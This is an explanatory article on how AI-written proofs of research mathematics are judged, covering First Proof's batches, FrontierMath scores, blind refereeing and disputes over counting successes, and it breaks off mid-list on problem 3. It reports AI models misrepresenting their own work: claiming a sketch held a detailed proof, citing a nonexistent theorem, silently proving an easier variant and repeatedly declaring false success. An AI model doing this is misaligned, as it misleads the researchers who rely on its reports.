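# How AI-generated solutions to research-level mathematics problems are evaluated

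## What has to be shown before an AI system can be said to have solved a research problem?

Artificial intelligence systems now write proofs of mathematical statements that nobody had proved before. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. When a system returns a proof, someone has to decide whether the proof is correct, whether it is new, and how much of the work the system did. Laboratories, university mathematicians and independent testers use methods ranging from expert reading to computer checks.

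Research-level problems are questions that arose in a mathematician's own research, as opposed to contest or textbook exercises. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns which polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse, and credited Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 with the discovery. In August OpenAI published AI results on ten further problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, written with the research group Epoch AI, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such results impressive but argue that they do not amount to a systematic study of what AI can do.

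### How mathematicians check a proof

A proof is a chain of deductions from axioms and established theorems to the statement being proved. A reader can in principle check every step, but authors write for colleagues and leave out whatever an expert can fill in. Checking a proof therefore requires readers who know the field well enough to supply the missing steps.

The authors check the solution first. A journal then sends the paper to referees, experts in the field who judge the solution, usually without pay. Later readers have the strongest reason to be careful, because they want to build on the result. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, describes a pipeline in which someone finds a proof, others verify it, someone writes a readable account, the community digests the result, and it eventually enters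 textbooks.

An AI-generated proof can get stuck near the start of this pipeline. The website erdosproblems.com collects problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Tao, such sites already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are likely to be correct, but no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters have said that they are not qualified to do so themselves.

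A numerical answer is easier to check than a proof, because a program can compare it with the correct number. A program can't check a proof by matching it to a reference copy, because one question can have several correct proofs or several valid counterexamples. For this reason, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which began a project to test AI on unpublished research questions, concludes that a human expert must do the grading for now.

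A single false inequality can invalidate a long proof, even one whose conclusion is true, and the referee has to find it. This is harder when a language model wrote the text. Tao observes that such text often dwells on trivialities and passes quickly over the most novel parts of an argument. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma (an intermediate result used to prove the main one), so a referee knows to read those parts slowly. A heavily polished AI text may have no such signs.

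Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, can make some of this reading unnecessary. A computer checks every step of the proof, provided someone has written both the statement and the whole argument as code.

### Five claims in one announcement

"The AI solved it" can mean any or all of the following:

1. The proof is correct.
2. It proves the intended statement, and not an easier one with similar wording.
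3. The result, or the argument for it, is new.
4. The system found the mathematics without help from a person.
5. The success is fairly counted, so that a reader knows how many failures stand beside it.

Evidence for one of these points rarely supports the others. For example, referees may find no errors in a proof without knowing how many other problems the system failed to solve.

In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its model has proved a statement about networks that a graph theorist posed in 2019. Two referees read the proof and find no error, and the graph theorist confirms that the theorem is the one she had in mind. A month later, a reader finds the central lemma, in different notation, in a 1987 paper that the proof does not cite. The company then releases its records. The model had stalled twice and continued only after an employee suggested treating dense and sparse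 networks separately. It had also failed on 140 other problems that the announcement did not mention.

This proof is correct and proves the intended statement. The result is new, since nobody had drawn that conclusion from the old lemma, but the main idea of the proof was already known. The model did not work alone, and the announcement did not indicate how often the model succeeds.

The intended statement can be harder to confirm than it sounds, because mathematicians often pose questions loosely. Part of Erdős problem 741 involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, and density has more than one standard definition. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent run by another team disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under a second, while the question remains open under a third. Whether this part of the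 problem has been solved depends on which definition Erdős intended.

Novelty comes in degrees. The least novel case is contamination, where the model reproduces a solution, or a close variant of one, from its training data or from material it can look up. A more novel solution combines known techniques in a way that nobody had tried, as much human research does. A problem's open status is weak evidence of novelty. Bloom, who runs erdosproblems.com, says that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He considers the unit distance conjecture different because mathematicians had written numerous papers on it.

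Autonomy, meaning how far the system produced the mathematical ideas without human help, is just as hard to reduce to yes or no. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, sorts collaborations into levels. Even at the highest level, the researcher brings an idea or a well-posed question and outlines a plan, sometimes with partial results and a list of failed strategies, then reviews and steers the work. A single hint about where to look may have been the decisive step, and an outsider needs a full record of what people typed to judge whether it was.

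Software also affects who or what deserves credit for a result. Many results come from a harness, which is software that calls a model many times, checks its work and assembles an answer. A harness is not human help during the run, but its success can't be credited to the model alone, because someone who puts the same question to the same model in a chat window may get a much worse proof.

A fair count of an AI system's successes starts from the sample, which is one complete output of a model on one problem, produced in one run. Samples can differ even when the model and the problem are the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 hard problems twice, once in its web app and once in Epoch's own test software. It solved six problems each time, but not the same six, so it solved eight in total. Its score was therefore 13% on either run,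 or 17% if a problem counts as solved after one success in two tries. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who sees only the 17% without an explanation will overrate the model.

The same effect is much larger when a laboratory chooses which problems to talk about. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". For example, OpenAI said that each of its ten results of August 2026 cost less than $2,000. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on his blog that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the ten successes came from twelve attempts or a thousand.

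### Two kinds of test problem

Testers who want that denominator have to fix a list of problems in advance, and they can draw it from two sources.

First Proof uses solved but unpublished problems, meaning that each problem's author has a proof that has never appeared in public, so a model cannot have seen it. Because the testers know that an answer exists, they can attribute a failure to the system rather than to the problem. They can also consult the author's proof while reading the system's, which helps them see where the difficulty lies even if the system took a different approach.

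Such problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with a few suitable ones a year. They restricted their first set to questions with proofs of roughly five pages or less, and many of these were lemmas from larger works, too small to publish alone. A problem cannot be reused once its answer is published. An author also cannot be certain that nobody else has published an equivalent result, so the organizers kept only questions for which trial runs with AI systems turned up no earlier answer.

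An open problem is a research-level problem with no known solution. A model has no complete solution to memorize, and a success contributes to mathematics as well as being a test result. But testers have no known solution to compare a model's answer with. Failure is also harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution of the kind the test demands.

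Solutions to some open problems can be checked directly. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, for example, is an explicit set of polynomials, which a reader can test by computing one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems includes only questions whose answers a program can check in this way. *About FrontierMath* (Epoch AI, 2026) adds that a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

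Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which a short computation cannot provide. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore took 68 open Erdős problems and required a proof or disproof of each in Lean. Their list will become less useful as a test as published solutions enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) proposes comparing later models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

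### Why testers moved from short answers to proofs

For some years, testers avoided grading proofs by asking research-style questions with short answers. The best-known example is FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) that more than 60 mathematicians helped write and Epoch AI released in November 2024. It began with 300 problems in three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to exploratory questions at the level of an early doctoral student. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them.

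Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath in July 2025, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent some weeks on a piece of research, then condensed the result into a question that a computer could mark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point. The model is also asked to explain its reasoning, but the explanation earns no points.

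When Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached the 13% mentioned above, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

These scores are not all based on the same questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after a review found errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4 it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43. Automatic marking is reliable only if the questions and stored answers are correct. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and held 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, which raised the suspicion that its models had an advantage. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro do not support that suspicion,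 since it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI held and 55% of those that OpenAI had never seen.

A more basic weakness was that a model could reach the right answer without working out the mathematics behind it. When FrontierMath Tier 4 opened, models had solved only three of its problems across all runs. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. He could know this only by reading the solution, because the benchmark gives the same point for a right answer reached by a shortcut.

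Most research questions call for a proof, and a lucky guess gets no credit when the task is to prove a statement. Scores on proof tasks also still leave room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems (3%) in the same season that it solved nearly all of Tier 4. The difficulty of writing proofs explains only part of that gap. Human mathematicians had also failed to solve the Erdős problems, and the model had to write its arguments in Lean, with one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300.

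## Why did the first public test, in February 2026, not settle how many problems AI had solved?

On February 5, 2026, the eleven mathematicians behind First Proof posted their first ten solved but unpublished problems online and invited anyone to try them with AI. They posted their own proofs in encrypted form and made them readable late on February 13, so participants had a little over a week.

The questions came from fields as different as quantum field theory and numerical linear algebra. Problem 6, for example, is to determine whether every network contains a fairly large set of points that are only weakly connected to each other, where "large" and "weakly" have exact definitions.

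On the project's website, the organizers defined success as an AI system autonomously producing a proof that met the usual levels of rigor and scholarship in the mathematical literature. The system could search the internet, but it could not rely on people for mathematical ideas or help finding the core of the problem. The organizers also asked participants to share full transcripts of their exchanges with the AI.

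Nobody enforced these conditions. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues confirm that the team did not grade the solutions either. Participants and onlookers discussed the proofs on Zulip, a chat forum, and the proofs were judged only by whatever informal consensus formed there. Abouzaid and colleagues had said from the start that the ten questions were not a benchmark. They wanted to learn how people would prompt the systems, how to grade the answers, and whether the team had missed any contamination.

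### The organizers' own trials

On February 4 and 5 the team gave the questions to two of the best public systems, Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. They used two prompts, one with an instruction not to search the web. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the systems produced confident proofs of every problem, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. Some runs did not produce a full proof. On problem 6, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro returned a partial result and a statement that it could not answer the question.

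Each problem's author commented on the best attempts, and several of the failed attempts answered a different question. In Problem 3, Lauren Williams of Harvard University asked for a process that jumps at random between states and spends a prescribed share of its time in each. Certain polynomials give those shares, and she ruled out processes that use the polynomials to set the chances of each jump. The models' best answer was the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any prescribed shares because it uses them to set those chances. The mathematics was valid, but Williams had excluded this kind of answer.

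Problem 2 asks for a single function that works for a whole family of objects. Some attempts used a different function for each object. That version of the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. Only some of those attempts mentioned the change.

Other answers were harder to classify. The best answers to problem 5 stated an essentially correct theorem and followed the human proof's outline, but they sketched or garbled some details. The organizers counted two problems as solved and left out problem 5, although a more lenient reader might have asked for revisions instead.

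### Earlier work on problems 1 and 9

Although the organizers had screened the questions for earlier answers, two of the ten had close relatives online.

Problem 1 asks whether, for a probability distribution from quantum field theory, adding a fixed smooth function to every random outcome leaves the same events with probability zero. The answer is no. Martin Hairer, who contributed the problem, had already posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. GPT-5.2 Pro quoted this note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof. The note revealed the answer but not a full proof, and none of the models in the trials managed to fill the gaps.

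The overlap was more serious for problem 9, because the models solved it. Joe Kileel, its author, had published a theorem with two colleagues in 2024, and the problem is a variant of that theorem for arrays with one more dimension. Scientific American describes the existing proof as nearly identical. Kileel said that a model that found and understood the paper would have a "warm-start". The best AI answer used the same equations as his solution but showed by a different argument that they had the required properties, so the model did not just copy his proof. Still, the success is weaker evidence that AI can solve problems that have no similar published theorem.

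Problem 10, the other success, also had a precedent. It asks for an efficient way to carry out a large computation on incomplete data. Tamara Kolda, who wrote the problem, judged the best AI answer better than her own because it needed fewer operations. She then searched for the main idea and found it in an older paper that the answer did not cite.

### OpenAI's submission

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems at midnight Pacific time on February 14, one minute after the deadline. The attempts came from an internal model that was still in training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote on social media that he and his colleagues believed six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six.

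Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI withdrew its claim on problem 2. It had at first thought its solution likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and further analysis by outsiders. It now stood by its solutions to problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 and described several others as still under review.

OpenAI also disclosed how its staff had helped the model. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed text back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they used their own judgment to choose the best of a few attempts. The company concluded that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

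Help with formatting adds no mathematics. A request to explain a step may add none either, although it shows the model where an expert has doubts. A suggestion to return to a particular strategy is more serious, because the organizers had ruled out help in finding the core of a problem. Outsiders cannot tell how much any of this help contributed. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI later proposed an automatic substitute for the manual prompting but had tested it on only one proof.

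The model also changed during the week. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, said that it solved problems 9 and 10 first and at least three more as training continued, with problem 4 coming two days after problem 6. No single version of the model is therefore known to have produced all five proofs.

### Google DeepMind's run

Google DeepMind used Aletheia, an agent built on Gemini in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. As Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, the team pasted in each problem exactly as the organizers had written it. Gemini 3 Deep Think then reviewed each proof, using a fixed prompt with instructions to act as a journal referee and declare the proof correct, fixable or wrong. If it judged a proof fixable, it rewrote the proof itself. This step removed one attempt at problem 3 and revised two other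 proofs. The team did not ask the system any follow-up questions, even about points they did not understand.

The team ran two versions of the agent, A and B, on different underlying models. Both produced candidate proofs for problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. For the other four, each version either reported that it had found no solution or returned nothing usable. Feng and colleagues designed the agent to hold back in this way because experts have limited time to check proofs. According to the final assessment, version A solved four problems and version B five, one of them disputed. The headline figure of six counts a problem as solved if either version solved it.

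The team emailed its solutions to the organizers 52 minutes before the deadline and published them on February 18. Mohammed Abouzaid, who leads First Proof, confirmed that the solutions existed before the deadline, so the team could not have copied them from the official answers.

At least two academic mathematicians, some of whom were partly affiliated with Google, assessed the solutions to each problem. The team interpreted "correct" as publishable after minor revisions. The experts agreed that at least one version had succeeded on five of the six problems.

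The experts did not agree on problem 8. The problem is to determine whether a special kind of surface in four-dimensional space, built from flat pieces, can always be smoothed out when exactly four pieces meet at every corner. Before the deadline, three outside specialists judged version B's proof correct. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team sought more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts accepted the proof, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighboring field considered it incomplete.

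The dispute was about how much detail a proof needs. None of the seven said the argument contained an error, but most found parts of it vague. One expert said the weakest part was the step that extends the smoothing from the corners along the edges. Abouzaid, who contributed the problem, had found errors at a similar point in the organizers' trials, where the models smoothed the corners correctly but failed to fit the pieces together. He thought those errors could be fixed with a lot more calculation. Whether problem 8 counts as solved therefore depends on how much work a reader allows under "minor revisions".

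Several other verdicts changed after the deadline. Three experts had quickly approved version A's proof of problem 8, but after a closer reading the team rated it inadequate. Version B's proof of problem 7 had arrived late, and the team, which had little expertise in the subject, had guessed that it was wrong. They later revised that verdict in the proof's favor. On problem 10, a miscommunication with one expert had led the team to mark a correct solution as incorrect.

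Problem 7 also shows how hard an error can be to find. Version A's proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that mathematicians compute from the shape of a space. Under this rule, if a symmetry pairs off all the points of a space, the space's Euler characteristic is twice that of the space obtained by merging each pair. The rule holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed the problem, described an infinite space for which both numbers are 1. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a later study of automated proof checking, calls the error fatal and highly concealed. To test whether an AI checker could find it, the study used a shortened version of the proof and added an assumption that specialists usually leave unstated. The checker might otherwise have objected to the missing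 assumption instead of the error.

Feng and colleagues write that there was "absolutely no human intervention" in producing the solutions. That claim covers the writing of the proofs, but people chose the preferred solution for each problem, and the team acknowledges using its own expertise to do so. It also notes that human selection from many attempts did not seem to break the rules, although it could greatly improve a system's results without showing that the system was more capable. The team had only two versions to choose from, so the possible gain was small. The evidence that no one intervened in producing the solutions comes from the team itself, since the organizers neither ran the system nor watched it run.

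### Attempts with public models

Other groups worked with publicly available models. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, describe prompting models repeatedly. When a model stopped making progress, they asked it to plan several new approaches. When it produced a claimed proof, they asked it to look for errors, then had a different model check the result. The group lost count of the premature claims of success. They reported AI solutions to problems 3 and 10 but described both as still under audit.

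Armstrong and colleagues also encountered contamination that encrypting the answers could not prevent. During one run, a model found a very recent online text containing a purported proof of almost exactly what it needed. The group suspected that another participant had written the text, and from then on told their models not to use references from 2026. When systems can search the internet during a public contest, one system's output can become another's source, whether or not it is correct.

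Some outside claims were much larger. *Lean 4 Formal Verification of 8/10 #1stProof Problems* (2026), a preprint from the National University of Singapore posted on February 13, announced complete computer-checked proofs of eight problems and partial results on the other two. It credited a joint "AI–Human Pipeline", so even correct proofs would not show what the AI had done alone. Althofer and Wolz (2026) were more cautious in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition*. They passed the questions back and forth between several AIs and found most of the answers "not fully satisfying".

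gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?* (2026), a blog post from March, reports a later claim about problem 6. The founder of the software company Cursor said that its coding system had run by itself for four days and found a stronger result than the official one. By then the official proof had been public for almost three weeks, so judging the claim requires knowing when the system ran and whether it could search the web.

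After the first discussions died down, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* put the number of problems solved by public models at three, counting the organizers' original two and one more from all the outside groups combined.

### Why the counts differ

Several totals were in circulation by the spring, and each depended on whose attempts it covered and who had judged them.

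| Attempts covered | Source of the judgment | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Public models in the organizers' trials | Authors of the problems | 2 |
| All attempts with public models | Scientific American | 3 |
| OpenAI's internal model | OpenAI, with outside feedback | 6 at first, then 5 |
| Aletheia, either version | Experts consulted by Google DeepMind | 6, one of them disputed |
| OpenAI and Aletheia combined | Scientific American | 8 |

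Both companies claimed problems 5, 9 and 10. OpenAI also claimed 4 and 6, and Aletheia 2, 7 and 8, for a total of eight. Excluding problem 8, whose proof is disputed, leaves seven. Also excluding problem 9, because of Kileel's earlier theorem, leaves six. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* gave the collective total as "at least six".

Stricter rules on autonomy would lower the total further, but nobody can say by how much, because the records of OpenAI's submission don't show which proofs depended on a suggestion or how many attempts each proof took. For Aletheia, a reader who objects to the choice between its two versions can look at either one separately.

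Even a generous count of solved problems gives little information about how often the systems were right. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, accepted that the models had together solved "maybe eight" problems but added that they had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Nobody could count the failed attempts because there was no common rule for submitting answers.

The organizers tried to remove some of these ambiguities in the second batch. They ran every system themselves, so no participant could supply hints or choose among outputs during the test, and they appointed expert referees to grade the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. To reduce the risk of contamination, they tried out the new problems only on services that kept no record of the queries. In the first round, Google had kept the queries for three days and OpenAI for 30.

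The difference between the companies' eight problems and the public's three remained unexplained. Scientific American lists better unreleased models, better software around them and undisclosed human help as possible reasons. Abouzaid had said the team would need to run any unreleased model itself, because otherwise "it's not clear what we're testing". The organizers allowed only publicly available models in the second batch, so its results could not show what the companies' internal systems had done without help in February.

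## How does blind grading by expert referees work, and what has it found?

In blind grading, referees do not know which system wrote a solution. First Proof used it for its second and third batches of ten problems, in June and October 2026, with about 30 mathematicians as referees each time.

### Choosing the problems

Between March and May, the organizers collected solved but unpublished problems for the second batch. They wanted problems that required a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages, up from roughly five in February. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems outside controlled trials, and not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September.

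Before the test, each contributor also registered a written statement describing what was new in the proof, how the argument worked and how hard the problem was, for example by how long it had taken to solve. Registering this in advance meant that contributors could not later call a problem easy just because a machine had solved it. Some also predicted how AI would do. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang of the University of Michigan, who wrote problem 8, gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction, but only a 40–50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly.

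In late April the contributors tried out their problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They used a service that retained no data and gave each model 30 minutes. The trials tested whether a model could understand the question, and whether a standard approach or a nearby published proof would answer it. Gilbert, a participant, mentions about 20 questions in *First Proof, Second Proof*, an account of how the problem set came together. The organizers dropped two after the trials, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

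None of the models in the trials solved any of the ten problems that the organizers finally chose. The set therefore leans toward problems that are hard for AI systems, and a score of 50% on it does not mean a system can solve half of all research problems. The trials did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the base model of three of the four systems in the test, because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention.

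One expert, suggested by the contributor, also checked each human proof for clarity and correctness, and some contributors revised their solutions. Without this review, an error in a human proof could have misled the referees who later compared the AI solutions with it. The organizers then balanced the final ten problems across fields, places and difficulty.

### Running the systems

Castelvecchi reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026) that the restriction to public models excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without a harness. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University entered ProofCouncil, a harness in which a "council" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviews ChatGPT's answers. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) entered a harness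 built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton entered Momus, a harness built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Between May 28 and June 1, the organizers started a new rented server for each harness, copied its code and a file with the ten problems to the server, and ran the program in a sealed software environment. The program could call its models and fetch some material such as research papers, but only the operator could connect to the server from outside. The program had 24 hours to return its solutions, each at most 12 pages long. The organizers then collected the solutions and logs and shut the server down.

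ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same prompt for every problem. The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, asked for a complete and rigorous proof with careful citations, told the model to "work very hard", and contained no mathematical hints.

Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy under these controls as "near-guaranteed", though people could still improve a harness before the test. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team told Castelvecchi that mathematicians had sent his group 30 problems within days to help fine-tune ProofCouncil. That work may have made the harness better at research mathematics in general, but it could not have supplied the idea behind a test problem the team had never seen.

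### Grading the solutions

The organizers gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only the editors knew which system had written it. The contributors suggested experts, and the organizers recruited three for each problem. Two or three of them graded each submission, depending on how intricate the editors judged it to be.

The referees met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. The referees were paid, partly from unrestricted donations by AI companies, including OpenAI. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own judgments. Because they knew that all the solutions came from AI systems, hiding the names could prevent bias for or against a particular company but not bias against machine-written proofs.

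Referees commented on novelty, writing and citations but gave the greatest weight to correctness. They chose one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless**: any disagreements concern style.
- **Minor revisions**: the solution has a few errors that an expert can readily correct.
- **Major revisions**: the strategy may work, but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant effort to repair.
- **Reject**: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

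The first two verdicts count as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions determines whether a solution passes. Some referees were unsure where to draw that line. The organizers told them to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had fixed any mathematical error or gap in the solution. The solution needed only minor revisions if the referee would be confident enough to accept the correction without reviewing it, and major revisions otherwise.

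One referee found a step in UCLA's proof of problem 2 unclear, but it turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks, and the proof passed. ProofCouncil's proof of problem 10, on algebras of infinite-dimensional operators, had the right approach. But one referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it, and another found that it omitted a needed part of a definition and didn't justify several computations. Both recommended major revisions.

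Under a separate rule, a referee could not rate a solution below minor revisions if its mathematics was correct and comprehensible, however poor its exposition or citations. For example, the referees agreed that UCLA's solution to problem 7 did not meet publication standards. It was far too long and used "admissible" throughout without defining it, but it passed because its arguments were correct. Gilbert had expected a stricter standard, writing before the results came out that proofs would have to get their citations right.

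The editors then read the reports and gave each submission a single verdict, which did not always match what most of its referees recommended. Two of three referees recommended major revisions for ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8, but the editors rejected it. The attempt relied on a supposedly known fact that does not appear in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work.

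### Results of the second batch

The four systems produced 39 submissions. The editors rated five essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions, so 17 passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
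| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed, but no single system passed all seven. The best submissions on problems 8 and 10 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected all four submissions on problem 4.

A harness did not always help. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own passed on the same five problems (1, 2, 6, 7 and 9). Castelvecchi ranks UCLA second and OpenAI third, but the verdicts do not clearly support that order, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had one more flawless solution. ProofCouncil passed on four of those five problems and also on 3 and 5.

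Technical failures affected two of the systems. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to that problem came from a separate retry, and all three referees found it mathematically correct and complete. On every other problem, ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main base model. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore consider it plausible that ProofCouncil would also have received a flawless verdict on problem 6.

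The Princeton team reported that at least four of Momus's calls to its model showed signs of a timeout or similar fault that had corrupted the runs. Momus was also the only system built mainly on Gemini. Its low score is therefore weak evidence of how Gemini compares with ChatGPT.

ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 was the strongest solution in the batch. The problem concerns an equation for heat flow with random noise and an extra push whenever the temperature is exactly zero. ProofCouncil proved that the system cannot have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Its method differed from the contributors', and one of its intermediate results was stronger than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, although they thought it could be better written.

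ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof of the same result but misquoted a theorem that applies to almost every starting state, using it as if it applied to every one. That difference was the problem's main difficulty. According to the editors, a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate, which is a good reason to have specialists do the grading.

Other errors were much easier to spot. Problem 4 asks for a proof of limits on how a map can carry one four-dimensional box onto another without enlarging the area of any surface inside it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth of MIT, who had contributed the problem. That paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result, but the editors rejected its submission because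 the problem asked for a proof of one specific statement.

The contributors' estimates of difficulty were poor predictors of which problems the systems would solve. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on problem 6, which concerns grid-like structures built from networks, and two of the three submissions were essentially flawless. Guth had solved problem 4 in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it, and no system solved it. All four systems solved problem 7, for which the contributors had found a counterexample after a few hours.

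Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder than the others but tended to lie further from the existing literature. Problem 2 fits that explanation, since its contributor, Richard Schwartz of Brown University, had adapted it from a theorem he had already published, and all three successful systems adapted his published proof. Schmitt's team examined the three unsolved problems and found that in some cases the systems lacked one unexpected idea that the human proof used to close the last gap. In others, they had the right overall approach but could not complete the details.

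### Problem 3 from submission to verdict

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich contributed problem 3 from a forthcoming paper. Take any non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each weight, toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, and add up the weights whose coins land heads. On average this total is p. The problem asks for which values of p the following holds, whatever the weights:

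Pr[total ≥ p] ≥ p

Simple examples rule out many values of p. With two weights of 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches p only if both coins land heads, which has probability p², less than p. With three weights of 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, the total reaches p only if at least two coins land heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, also less than p. The remaining values are those from 0 to 1/3, together with 1/2 and 1.

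The contributors suspected that the inequality might hold for p up to 1/3, but they had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. In their registered statement, they describe the main new idea as a link to the almost 40-year-old Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. It states that if n numbers have a non-negative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of all groups of k of those numbers also have a non-negative sum.

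Subtracting 1/n from each of n weights that add up to 1 gives n numbers that add up to zero. A group of k of these numbers has a non-negative sum exactly when the corresponding weights total at least k/n. According to the conjecture, a randomly chosen group of k weights therefore totals at least k/n with probability at least k/n. This is the inequality from problem 3 with p = k/n, except that the group has a fixed size, whereas the number of heads varies. The contributors handled this difference with a coupling argument, which compares two random processes by running them together. A known partial result on the conjecture then gave them the bound of 10⁻⁴⁶.

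They warned in the same statement that proving the inequality up to 1/3 might be about as hard as proving the whole conjecture. The contributors had therefore answered only part of their own question, and the referees could not reasonably require a complete answer from an AI system.

The four submissions went in different directions:

- ProofCouncil ruled out all values between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appeared to be new.
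- UCLA's harness correctly ruled out the same values but based the rest of its proof on a false lemma. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it.
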